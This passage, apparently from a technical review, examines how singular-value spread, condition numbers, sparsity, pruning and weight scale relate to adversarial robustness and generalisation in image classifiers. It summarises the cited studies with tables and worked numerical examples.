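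The same thing can happen with singular values. Suppose a penalty halves the Frobenius norm of the original layer in the first table, from 10 to 5. If the ratio falls from 25 to 9, the spectral norm drops from 2 to 1.67 and the layer becomes less sensitive. If the ratio falls to 4, the spectral norm rises to 2.5. At a ratio of 6.25, the spectral norm stays at 2.

*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Langenberg and colleagues in which a nuclear-norm penalty substantially improved adversarial robustness. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite with the same kind of penalty, but they undid its effect on the Frobenius norm after every update. This difference may explain the conflicting results, because without that step the penalty can shrink all the singular values, including the largest.

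Learning rate has a similar turning point. In Barsbey and colleagues' small networks, raising the learning rate at first improved robustness to L∞ attacks, but the benefit quickly disappeared once higher rates began to concentrate the weight in fewer neurons. No penalty caused this concentration, so the weakness doesn't depend on how the concentration comes about.

People usually accept this kind of concentration because they want to prune the network (remove its less important parts). Barsbey and colleagues compared two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, one with the neuron penalty and one without. The network without the penalty was more accurate before pruning, on both clean and attacked images, but it lost accuracy faster as they removed more filters. The penalised network did not match the other's initial accuracy at any level of pruning.

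Two changes suggested by the theory reduced the loss. One was to remove the same share of the weight from every layer instead of the same share of the filters. The other was to penalise differences in size among the largest 5% of filters, which reduces the spread without making the network harder to prune.

### Lowering the ratio at a fixed spectral norm

Stable rank normalisation, the method that Sanyal and colleagues propose, lowers the ratio while keeping the spectral norm fixed. At each training step it does the following for every layer:

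1. Estimate the largest singular value by power iteration and divide the matrix by it, so that the spectral norm is 1.
2. Leave the strongest direction alone.
3. If the ratio is above the target, multiply all the other singular values by the same factor, chosen to bring the ratio down to the target.

For a 3 × 3 identity matrix and a target ratio of 2, the result is diag(1, 0.71, 0.71). Deleting one direction would also give a ratio of 2, but it would change the matrix more.

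On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet reached 73.2% test accuracy with this method, compared with 72.4% for ordinary training and 71.5% for spectral normalisation alone. The networks were also worse at memorising random labels, which is a good sign because random labels have no pattern to learn. Both results agree with the fixed-spectral-norm calculation, in which a lower ratio means a smaller capacity term.

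The trained ResNet was also much less sensitive to random noise in its input than one with spectral normalisation alone, even though the product of spectral norms was the same. A single linear layer shows why. Add independent Gaussian noise to every input value, with a standard deviation equal to the length of the image vector x. The average squared change in the output, relative to the squared output, is

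‖W‖_F²·‖x‖² / ‖Wx‖² ≥ ‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖₂².

The ratio is therefore the lowest relative noise sensitivity the layer can have. Sensitivity is this low when the image lies along the layer's strongest direction.

An attacker doesn't spread the change over all directions, so this argument doesn't carry over to adversarial robustness. Lowering the ratio could even help the attacker. Suppose a layer changes from diag(2, 2) to diag(2, 0.5), which keeps the spectral norm at 2 and lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.06. The output for an image at (0, 1) shrinks from length 2 to 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the first input value moves the output by 0.2 in both cases, but this is 10% of the original output and 40% of the new one. The change does no such damage if the image lies along the strong direction. The effect on an attack therefore depends on whether training has aligned the strong directions with the images.

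There is some evidence that a low ratio makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input. Sanyal and colleagues also applied the method to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They measured how much the discriminator's output changed between pairs of real and generated images, relative to the distance between the images. Lower ratios reduced this sensitivity, although the upper bound from the spectral norms did not change. With the lowest target, a tenth of the maximum ratio, the discriminator could no longer tell real images from generated ones, and a network that fails at its task can easily have low sensitivity.

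These measurements compare typical images and don't search for the most damaging change, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial attacks.

### Low rank without a dominant direction

A layer can have low rank without one singular direction dominating. In *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) trained low-rank networks while limiting each layer's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one. Like the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio, the condition number does not change when a layer's weights are rescaled.

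They found that ordinary low-rank training made the condition numbers of a small MNIST network increase sharply, while those of the full network grew only moderately. They attribute this to the low-rank network having fewer parameters and compensating with very large singular values.

Their method moves every singular value outside a narrow band around the root mean square of all of them into that band. If the upper end of the band is 1.1 times the lower end, singular values of 3 and 1 become 2.34 and 2.13. The Frobenius norm stays at about 3.16, the spectral norm falls from 3 to 2.34, and the ratio of their squares rises from 1.11 to 1.83. Each correction raises the ratio while barely changing the Frobenius norm, which should make the layer less sensitive. The rest of training can still change either norm.

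The table shows their results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The FGSM budget is 0.006, or about 1.5/255.

| Training method | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Full rank, all singular values equal | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Low rank, no limit | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Low rank, condition number at most 1.5 | 50% | 90.0% | 48.8% |
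| Low rank, condition number at most 1.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Low rank, all singular values equal | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Low rank, no limit | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| Low rank, condition number at most 1.5 | 80% | 88.8% | 37.9% |
| Low rank, condition number at most 1.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
| Low rank, all singular values equal | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

At both levels of compression, the low-rank network was more accurate under attack with any of the limits than without one. With half of the parameters removed and a limit of 1.1, its accuracy was almost 6 points higher than the full network's. With 80% removed, its accuracy stayed below the full network's 46.4% under every limit.

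But making the singular values more equal did not always help. At 50% compression, the network with perfectly equal values did 10.5 points worse than the one whose values could differ by 10%. The full-rank network with equal singular values, which has the highest possible ratio in every layer, did slightly worse than the ordinary network, although it did slightly better on MNIST (95.0% against 93.3% at a budget of 0.06). The results support avoiding dominant directions in low-rank networks, but not pushing the ratio as high as possible. They also rely on a weak, one-step attack.

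The condition number is also an imperfect guide to sensitivity. The matrix diag(1, 0.001) has a condition number of 1,000, yet it never magnifies a change to its input. Savostianova and colleagues chose the condition number because they cared about the change relative to the size of the output, which can be large when the image lies along a direction that the matrix shrinks heavily.

### Disturbing the weights instead of the image

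Zhang and colleagues found that networks with more evenly distributed singular values retained more of what they had learned. They changed the weights through further training and did not perturb the inputs, so their result concerns forgetting rather than adversarial attacks.

The researchers compared two small transformers that had both learned to add numbers modulo 67 with 100% test accuracy. One was trained with AdamW, an ordinary optimiser. The other came from a sampling method borrowed from physics, which looks for solutions in the regions of weight space that contain the most networks with a given training loss and test accuracy. In both networks, the vector of all weights had a fixed length of 30, which fixes the Frobenius norm of the whole network but not of each layer.

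They measured how evenly the singular values were distributed with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ.

The entropy-based effective rank equals the number of nonzero singular values when they are all equal, and is close to 1 when one dominates. For diag(3, 4) it is 1.98, while the squared Frobenius-to-spectral ratio is 1.56, because the ratio depends more heavily on the largest singular value.

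The sampled network had a much higher effective rank in its attention layers and both feed-forward layers. For example, one attention matrix had an effective rank of 96.8 in the sampled network and 2.2 in the other. Zhang and colleagues then added 500 unrelated examples to the training data and continued training until the networks had memorised them.

| Added examples | Accuracy on the original task, AdamW network | Accuracy on the original task, sampled network |
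|---|---|---|
| Random | about 75% | about 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

Both networks still had the original training examples and continued to fit them, so the AdamW network lost part of the general rule while retaining the individual cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network whose learned information is spread over many directions can do without some of them. The sampled network's effective rank did fall during the extra training but remained much higher than the AdamW network's in these layers.

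They describe the link with effective rank as a correlation. They repeated the extra training with ten random seeds, but always started from the same two networks, which differed in training loss and in how they were produced, as well as in effective rank. The result agrees in direction with the fixed-Frobenius argument but doesn't test it, because the perturbation was different and the norms of individual layers could vary.

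Concentrated singular values seem to be a good sign that a network has learned the rule. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, trained small transformers on 12 arithmetic tasks and studied the final layer, which turns the internal representation into scores. The layer's singular values were spread out while a network was only memorising its training examples, and became concentrated when it began to answer new ones correctly. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose two networks had both learned the rule and had similar effective ranks in that layer (70.7 and 73.3) before the extra training.

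## Are sparse networks more robust?

Moderate pruning sometimes makes a network more robust, but extreme pruning tends to make it less robust. There is little evidence that sparsity can rank trained networks by robustness.

Studies of sparsity test whether adversarial training makes weights sparse, whether making weights sparse makes a network more robust, or whether the sparser networks in a varied collection tend to be more robust. These questions can have different answers. For example, adversarial training could leave many weights near zero as a side effect, in which case setting weights to zero by other means might not improve robustness.

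### Does adversarial training make weights sparse?

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that further training on attacked images made some weight matrices sparser and closer to low rank. They tested this on two small networks that had finished ordinary training. One was a fully connected network for MNIST digits with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the other was a convolutional network for small pictures of clothing. The effect was clearest in the matrix that connects the pixels to the first hidden layer of the fully connected network, and in the first two layers of the convolutional network.

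In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) found the opposite in much larger networks. They compared 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary versions of the same 13 architectures. The robust models contain more than 600 million 3×3 filters, one for each pair of input and output channels in a layer. Fewer of these filters were sparse than in the ordinary models, although the first layers, and the deepest ones on CIFAR-10, were exceptions to the general pattern.

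The two studies define sparsity differently. Langenberg and colleagues divide the sum of a matrix's absolute weights by its Frobenius norm. This ratio needs no threshold, and a lower value means a sparser matrix. If s weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is √s. Gavrikov and Keuper count whole filters, and call a filter sparse if its largest weight is at most 1% of the largest weight in the layer. The table applies both definitions, and a count of individual weights, to three filters from a layer whose largest weight is 1.

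| 3×3 filter | Absolute sum divided by Frobenius norm | Weights of at most 0.01 | Sparse as a whole filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, eight of 0 | 1 | 8 of 9 | no |
| Nine weights of 0.3 | 3 | 0 of 9 | no |
| Nine weights of 0.005 | 3 | 9 of 9 | yes |

The first filter is as sparse as possible by one definition and not sparse at all by the other. Filters like it are common in the first layer of robust models. Gavrikov and Keuper found that almost all of these models had many first-layer filters that mostly add up the colour channels of a single pixel, so most of their nine weights must be small. They suggest that such a filter, followed by ReLU, removes small perturbations by cutting off everything below a threshold. So the studies may well agree about the first layer, where the earlier one found its clearest effect.

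In deeper layers the difference is more likely to be real, and network size could explain it. A large network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 has far more filters than it needs, and many of them contribute nothing. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that adversarial training uses this spare capacity because it is a harder task. A network with 20 neurons per layer has little spare capacity. Gavrikov and Keuper's ImageNet results fit this explanation, since even the ordinary models had few sparse filters there and the robust ones differed less from them. Those ordinary ImageNet models were still not robust, so having few unused filters does not by itself make a network robust.

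Part of the difference may also come from the training data, because some of the RobustBench models had extra data and the CIFAR versions that Gavrikov and Keuper trained for comparison did not.

### Does making a network sparse make it robust?

In a linear classifier, sparsity can help against L∞ attacks because changing every pixel by up to ε can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A hundred weights of 0.1 have the same Frobenius norm as a single weight of 1, but with ε = 0.1, an L∞ attack can move the first classifier's score by 1 and the second's by only 0.1. An L2 attack of length 0.1 can move either score by 0.1, so sparsity gives no advantage against L2 attacks.

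Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, confirmed this difference with linear classifiers on MNIST. As they removed weights, accuracy under L∞ attacks rose, but the average length of a successful L2 attack stayed the same or fell slightly.

They also proved a theorem for deep ReLU networks. If one deletes each weight in layer j at random with probability α_j, the expected local Lipschitz constant (the one that applies near a given image) is at most

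c · (1 − η(α₁, α₂, …)),

where c depends on the original weights and η grows with every α_j. This seems to show that sparser networks are smoother, but the proof gets η from the chance that every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive. A network in that state gives the same output whatever the image. In a wide network this chance is tiny. If one deletes 90% of the weights at random, a neuron with 300 inputs loses all of them with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem also leaves out the margin, which deletion can shrink, so it gives little reason to expect a useful network to become more robust.

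The experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues trained ten networks of each type, then repeatedly removed the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. They used two small networks on MNIST, and a VGG-like network and a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, all without adversarial training. As sparsity increased, both kinds of robustness rose and then fell. L2 robustness sometimes dropped sharply before clean accuracy did, so someone who checked only clean accuracy would have pruned too far in those cases.

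They also tested two extremely sparse networks from an earlier pruning study and their dense originals. The one-step attack is an L∞ attack. The last column gives the average length of the change that DeepFool, an L2 attack, needed to flip a prediction. Higher values are better in the last two columns.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under one-step attack | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
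| LeNet-300-100 (fully connected) | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 (fully connected) | 98.21% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 99.07% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The sparse LeNet-300-100 was more robust under one attack and less robust under the other, so whether sparsity improves robustness can depend on the attack, even for a single network.

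These results have two weaknesses. Testing with a one-step attack overestimates robustness, especially in networks without adversarial training. Each round of pruning also added more training, so the sparse networks differed from the dense ones in training as well as sparsity.

Instead of pruning, Langenberg and colleagues added the sum of absolute weights to the training loss to encourage sparsity, and the nuclear norm to encourage low rank. After ordinary training, an attack with a budget of 0.05 caused both networks to misclassify nearly every image they had classified correctly. The penalties lowered this share substantially, but adversarial training lowered it further. Strengthening the nuclear-norm penalty on the convolutional network's second layer improved robustness, but clean accuracy fell from 89.2% without that penalty to 84.0% at its strongest.

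Both penalties also shrink the weights, so the benefit may come from smaller weights rather than structure. When Barsbey and colleagues controlled for scale, concentrating the weight in a few neurons reduced robustness, but removing some of the inputs to each neuron can increase it.

### Pruning with adversarial training

Pruning matters most when combined with adversarial training, the usual way to make a network robust. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, tested several pruning methods in this combination and concluded that sparsity improves robustness. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports a more limited benefit. Sparse adversarial training greatly reduced the robust generalisation gap, while robust accuracy stayed competitive with that of dense networks. Sparsity may therefore reduce overfitting to the attacked training images without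 improving accuracy much on attacked test images.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that moderate sparsity improves robustness by lowering the Lipschitz constant, but that too much makes the weight matrices ill-conditioned. Their definition of the condition number κ includes zero singular values, so κ becomes infinite when pruning empties an entire row or column.

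Their main theorem is

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W),

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores. They reason that sparsity makes ‖W‖ small, which forces κ up if L stays the same. But for a single linear layer with the spectral norm, L is never more than 2‖W‖, so the left side is at most 1, while κ is always at least 1. The inequality therefore holds at any level of sparsity and can't show that pruning raises κ. An empty row is also harmless in itself, since a neuron without inputs magnifies nothing.

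Their method removes the weights whose deletion would least change the loss on attacked images, and adds a penalty during training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for WRN28-10 on CIFAR-10. HYDRA and MAD are earlier pruning methods designed to preserve robustness.

| Method | 90% of weights removed | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 49.2% | 47.5% |
| MAD | 49.5% | 47.6% |
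| Feng and colleagues' method without the penalty | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| Feng and colleagues' method with the penalty | 54.1% | 53.5% |

Raising sparsity from 90% to 95% led to a loss of 4.3 points without the penalty and about half a point with it. The penalty clearly helps very sparse networks, but it is less clear whether it does so by lowering the condition number. The penalty sums log(0.0001 + ‖W‖_F²) over the layers, so it directly penalises the size of the weights, and scaling down all the weights in a matrix by the same factor leaves its condition number unchanged. Feng and colleagues report that condition numbers stayed lower during training with their method, but the penalty also pushed the weights to shrink, so either change could explain the gain in robustness.

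The evidence that moderate sparsity helps is weaker. Feng and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD rose from 68.68% in the dense network to 72.76% at 90% sparsity. But in their main results, accuracy is only 57.63% for the same architecture, dataset, sparsity and attack. They don't explain this 15-point gap, though the two experiments may have used different forms of adversarial training.

Differences in testing also make the wider literature hard to compare. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, reviewed 26 methods for producing networks that are both sparse and robust. Of these, 15 prune after training, six before and five during. By their count, only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, partly because a few are older than the attack. For three of the methods, the PGD tests used fewer than 10 steps, which is too few to be reliable. Nearly all the evaluations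 used a single attack budget, so they don't show how quickly robustness falls as the budget grows.

Piras and colleagues built a benchmark that tests pruned networks, mainly ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, under the same conditions. Barsbey and colleagues summarise such benchmarks as showing that elaborate rules for choosing which weights to remove have only marginal benefits over pruning based on the weights alone.

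Most of these methods are designed to lose as little robustness as possible, so a method can beat all its rivals and still produce a network less robust than the dense original. Some loss is likely, according to Piras and colleagues, because a robust network has to keep its decision boundary away from a whole region around each image. This takes a more complex boundary, which is harder to represent with fewer weights. The law of robustness also favours large networks, although it concerns networks that fit noisy labels.

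### Do sparser networks rank higher?

The main evidence on ranking comes from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks at 8/255, using the same training settings, and then tested each network against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

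They use "robust generalisation" to mean performance across all these attacks, including types not used in training, rather than the robust generalisation gap. Their main score is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Architecture | AutoAttack, L∞ | PGD, L2 | PGD, L1 | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
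| CoAtNet (attention and convolution) | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT (transformer) | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| WideResNet (convolutional) | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNet (convolutional) | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| CvT (attention and convolution) | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

PVTv2 and CoAtNet ranked highest for robustness, and their weights were also the most tightly clustered around zero. Liu and colleagues count a weight as near zero if it is below 1% of the largest weight. By this definition, 65% of ViT's weights were near zero, compared with 15% of ResNet's.

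This ranking depends heavily on the target. Under the L∞ attack used in training, ResNet beat PVTv2 by 7 points. Across all 20 architectures, Kendall's τ between accuracy under L∞ AutoAttack and accuracy under every attack is −0.38, so a measure that ranks networks well for one tends to rank them badly for the other. The denser networks also did better on corrupted images. After adversarial training, ResNet classified 79.2% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly and PVTv2 69.1%, largely because ResNet was much more accurate on clean images.

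Liu and colleagues explain the link to sparsity with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. For a linear classifier whose weight vector has a p-norm of at most Θ, they cite a theorem that an attack with budget ε adds at most

ε · Θ · d^{1 − 1/p} / √n

to the complexity, where d is the number of input values and n the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. The factor d^{1 − 1/p} is about 55 if the limit applies to the length of the weight vector (p = 2), and 1 if it applies to the sum of the absolute weights (p = 1). They conclude that limiting the absolute sum, which encourages sparse weights, improves robust generalisation. They extend the argument to a simplified transformer, and their plots for CoAtNet show that its attention weights are the sparsest part of the network.

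But the bound depends on the size of the weights, not on how many are near zero. Multiplying a sparse weight vector by 10 leaves it equally sparse but makes the weight term in the bound ten times larger. That term comes from an L∞ attack, which moves a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. So the theory concerns the gap between performance on training and test images under an L∞ attack, while the sparse architectures did better under L1 and L2 attacks.

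### Is it sparsity or the architecture?

PVTv2 and ResNet differ in much more than the number of weights near zero, so isolating the effect of sparsity requires varying it within a single architecture. Liu and colleagues did this for ResNet by penalising the sum of the absolute values of its weights during adversarial training. Accuracy under every attack rose by only about 2 points, although ResNet trailed some of the transformers by 10 to 20. Stronger penalties lowered clean accuracy, and the result was very sensitive to the strength of the penalty. They conclude that building sparsity into the architecture would be better than adding it with a penalty, but the small gain could equally mean that sparsity is not the main cause of the difference in robustness.

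They also varied how many of CoAtNet's four stages use attention.

| Stages with attention | Accuracy under every attack |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30.3% |
| 2 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 26.7% |
| 0 | 27.6% |

One study reports that adding attention stages made the weights sparser, yet the network with one stage did worse than the network with none. Even if performance had risen steadily with the number of stages, this would not have shown that sparsity was the cause, because changing the number of stages also changes how the network combines information from different parts of the image.

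Patch size had a much larger effect. A transformer cuts the image into square patches before processing it. Reducing PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels wide to 1 lowered the share of images it classified correctly under every attack from 33.5% to 21.1%, but raised its accuracy under the L∞ attack alone from 38.2% to 46.6%. With small patches, a transformer shows much the same strengths and weaknesses as a ResNet. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make the network focus on fine local texture, as convolutional networks do, so it fits the attack used in training too closely. This would explain much of the difference between architectures without reference to sparsity.

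The ImageNet results fit both explanations. About 95% of ViT's weights and 92% of ResNet's were near zero, and ViT's lead under every attack was 4.7 points, compared with 14.9 on CIFAR-10. The lead shrank along with the difference in sparsity, as expected if sparsity matters. But two architectures on two datasets provide very little evidence, and the much larger training set could have reduced both differences.

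### How the threshold changes the count

Setting the threshold at 1% of the largest weight makes the number of near-zero weights depend on a single weight. Suppose a layer has a million weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest will be about 5, so the threshold is about 0.05 and about 4% of the weights count as near zero. If one weight grows to 100, the threshold rises to 1 and the share rises to about 68%, although the other 999,999 weights haven't changed.

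This change only slightly lowers the threshold-free ratio that Langenberg and colleagues use, from about 798 to 794. But the ratio grows with the size of the layer. With the same normal distribution, it is about 8 for a layer of 100 weights and about 80 for a layer of 10,000. Comparing layers of different sizes therefore requires dividing the ratio by the square root of the number of weights.

Measured sparsity also depends on the scale of the weights. With a fixed threshold such as 0.01, shrinking all the weights makes a network look sparser. A threshold relative to the largest weight avoids this dependence only if each layer has its own threshold, and Liu and colleagues seem to use the largest weight in the whole network. Multiplying the first of two consecutive layers like the one above by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged, but it raises the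 threshold from 0.05 to 0.5. Still only 4% of the first layer's weights fall below the threshold, but now practically all of the second layer's do. Measured sparsity rises from 4% to 52% with no change in robustness.

Attention layers can also be rescaled without changing their output, for example by multiplying the query matrix by 10 and dividing the key matrix by 10. Architectures with different kinds of layers may end up with very different weight scales after training, so scale alone could explain part of the difference between ViT's 65% and ResNet's 15%. Weight histograms have the same weakness, since a narrow peak around zero may only mean that most weights are small compared with a few large ones elsewhere.

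Pruning experiments largely avoid these problems, because a deleted weight is exactly zero and stays zero under any rescaling.

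## Why does the sign of a correlation change between training regimes?

A measure can correlate positively with robustness in one study and negatively in another, and both results can be correct. The studies may have used different targets or optimisers, or varied different training settings. The size of the weights can also change while every prediction stays the same. Some relationships rise over one range and fall over another, so a study of similar networks may find only one of these trends.

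### Large norms can go with large gaps and high robust accuracy

In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training across 88 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, taking 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms was consistently larger after adversarial training than after standard training of the same architecture. The table adds the errors on clean images to the VGG-19 results given earlier.

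| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean training images | 0% | 0% |
| Error on clean test images | 10.45% | 26.34% |
| Error on attacked training images | 100% | 0.02% |
| Error on attacked test images | 100% | 58.92% |
| Generalisation gap | 10.45 points | 26.34 points |
| Robust generalisation gap | 0 points | 58.90 points |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 41.08% |

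The adversarially trained network has larger norms, larger gaps and higher robust accuracy than the other network. Across these two networks, the norm therefore correlates positively with all three targets, so a larger norm accompanies worse results on both gaps but better robust accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a version of the robust generalisation gap that takes margins into account. For d layers of width h, m training images no longer than B, an attack budget of ε and a margin of γ, it is proportional to

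(B + ε) · h · √(d·log d) · ∏‖W_i‖_F / (γ√m).

The bound also holds for the standard network, but it can't explain why that network's gap is zero. Xiao and colleagues set this case aside as degenerate.

They suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit attacked training images, so adversarial training increases the weight norms. Strong weight decay did not remove the difference in norms between adversarial and standard training. The smallest weight-norm figure they report for adversarial training is 6.01 × 10^12, about three times the 1.90 × 10^12 for standard training.

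*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) makes a similar argument about the complexity needed to represent a classifier. Under the paper's assumptions, a classifier that is accurate on clean inputs needs complexity polynomial in D, the number of input values. Withstanding attacks on the N training examples alone adds only about N·D, but withstanding attacks on new examples can require complexity exponential in D. So higher complexity may be necessary for robustness, even though networks can also use it to memorise attacked training examples.

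The following six networks are invented to show how a sign can reverse.

| Training | Norm | Accuracy on attacked training images | Robust accuracy | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Standard | 12 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Standard | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | 20 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Adversarial | 25 | 90% | 47% | 43 points |
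| Adversarial | 30 | 100% | 44% | 56 points |

Nine of the 15 pairs match a standard network with an adversarially trained one, and in all nine the higher norm goes with higher robust accuracy. The three pairs of standard networks are tied, and in the three pairs of adversarially trained networks the higher norm goes with lower robust accuracy. The pooled correlation with robust accuracy is therefore τ = (9 − 3)/15 = +0.4, although the correlation is −1 within adversarial training. The correlation with the robust generalisation gap stays positive, at +0.8 across all six networks and +1 within adversarial training.

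The network with the smallest norm of all six has no robustness, but among only the adversarially trained networks, the one with the smallest norm is the most robust.

The sign of the correlation depends on whether accuracy on attacked training images or the gap rises faster with the norm. Robust accuracy equals the first minus the second, so in straight-line fits its slope is the difference between their slopes. Within adversarial training, each extra unit of norm goes with 2 more points of training accuracy and 2.6 more points of gap, so robust accuracy falls by 0.6 points. Across all six networks, training accuracy rises by 5.96 points per unit and the gap by 3.11, so robust accuracy rises by 2.85 points.

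The same three lines can be fitted to real networks. If the norm's slope with the gap keeps its sign across regimes and only its slope with robust accuracy reverses, the reversal comes from differences in how well the networks fit attacked training images. Kim and colleagues found that even at a fixed architecture, a high Frobenius product went with both a larger gap, which is worse, and higher robust accuracy, which is better.

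### Weights can grow without changing the function

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the previous layer's output to a standard size. Multiplying that previous layer's weights by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and the normalisation cancels this. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) lists such rescalings for modern image classifiers. In a ResNet, for example, one can also multiply the scaling factors inside a batch normalisation layer by 10 and divide the next convolution's weights by 10.

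Zhang and Louis show that ordinary training choices can produce the same effect. Let θ be the vector of all weights, and suppose that the network computes the same function for θ and cθ, for any positive c. The loss L is then the same too, but its gradient at cθ is 1/c times its gradient at θ. A gradient step from cθ with a learning rate of c²η therefore gives

cθ − c²η · (1/c)∇L(θ) = c(θ − η∇L(θ)).

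The resulting weights are c times those the original network reaches with learning rate η, so the two networks still compute the same function.

Their theorem extends this to a full training run with momentum, which carries over part of each update into the next. One run keeps its learning rate η and weight decay λ constant. The other multiplies its learning rate by 1/α² after every update, where α is slightly below 1. After the first step, it sets its weight decay at step t to

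λ_t = α^{2t−1} · (α² − α(1 − λη + β) + β) / η,

where β is the momentum factor. After t updates, its weights are exactly α^{−t} times those of the first run, and both networks make the same predictions.

The two networks' norms can differ greatly. With a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, the theorem allows α = 0.9996. After 10,000 updates, the second network's weights are about 55 times larger, and the product of eight squared Frobenius norms is more than 10^27 times larger. Its Frobenius-to-spectral ratios are the same as the first's. The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same robust accuracy and gaps.

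Zhang and Louis tested this on MNIST with a fully connected network that had normalisation after every hidden layer. They froze the final layer because no normalisation follows it, so scaling it would change the scores. As they made the learning rate grow faster, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed near 10%. A PAC-Bayes measure that had been among the most stable in their other tests rose in the same way.

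This kind of growth does little harm to a ranking if it affects every network equally, but it can reverse a correlation when training schedules differ. For example, if the more robust networks in one collection had long runs with growing weights, a large norm would look like a sign of robustness. The correlation would reverse in a collection where the less robust networks had those runs.

Jiang and colleagues folded batch normalisation into the weights, which removes this growth because the normalisation's scaling factor cancels it. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, computes a new scaling factor for each input, so it has no single factor to fold into the weights.

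One can test whether the scale of the weights causes the sign reversal by rescaling the weights of every layer directly before a normalisation layer to a Frobenius norm of 1, checking that the predictions have not changed, and recomputing the correlation. If the reversal disappears, the scale of the weights caused it.

A complexity measure can be unaffected by rescaling the weights and still correlate with test error in the wrong direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness by changing each weight in proportion to its size, which makes the result independent of rescalings that leave the network's outputs unchanged. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between this measure and test error was close to zero or negative, although theory suggests that it should be positive.

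### Optimisers reach different solutions

An optimiser can also change a measure by leading training to a different function. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50s on sets of 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When Adam's learning rate was lowered to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. Zhang and Louis report that these changes barely affected the test error. They divide the path norm by the square root of the number of training images, but this can explain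 only a factor of about 22 in its decline.

The path norm could also change after the network had fitted its training set. In one SGD run, training accuracy reached 100% after about 27 epochs, and the path norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, accuracy reached 100% after about 114 epochs, and the path norm kept rising. Zhang and Louis suggest that training continues to increase the class scores after the network classifies every training image correctly, and that Adam amplifies this growth.

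In an experiment with wrong labels, changing the learning rate reversed the sign of the correlation between path norm and test error. Mislabelling more of the 10,000 training images raises the test error, so a complexity measure that tracks test error should rise too. With SGD, the path norm rose at a learning rate of 0.1 but fell at 0.001. A tenfold change in Adam's learning rate also reversed the trend.

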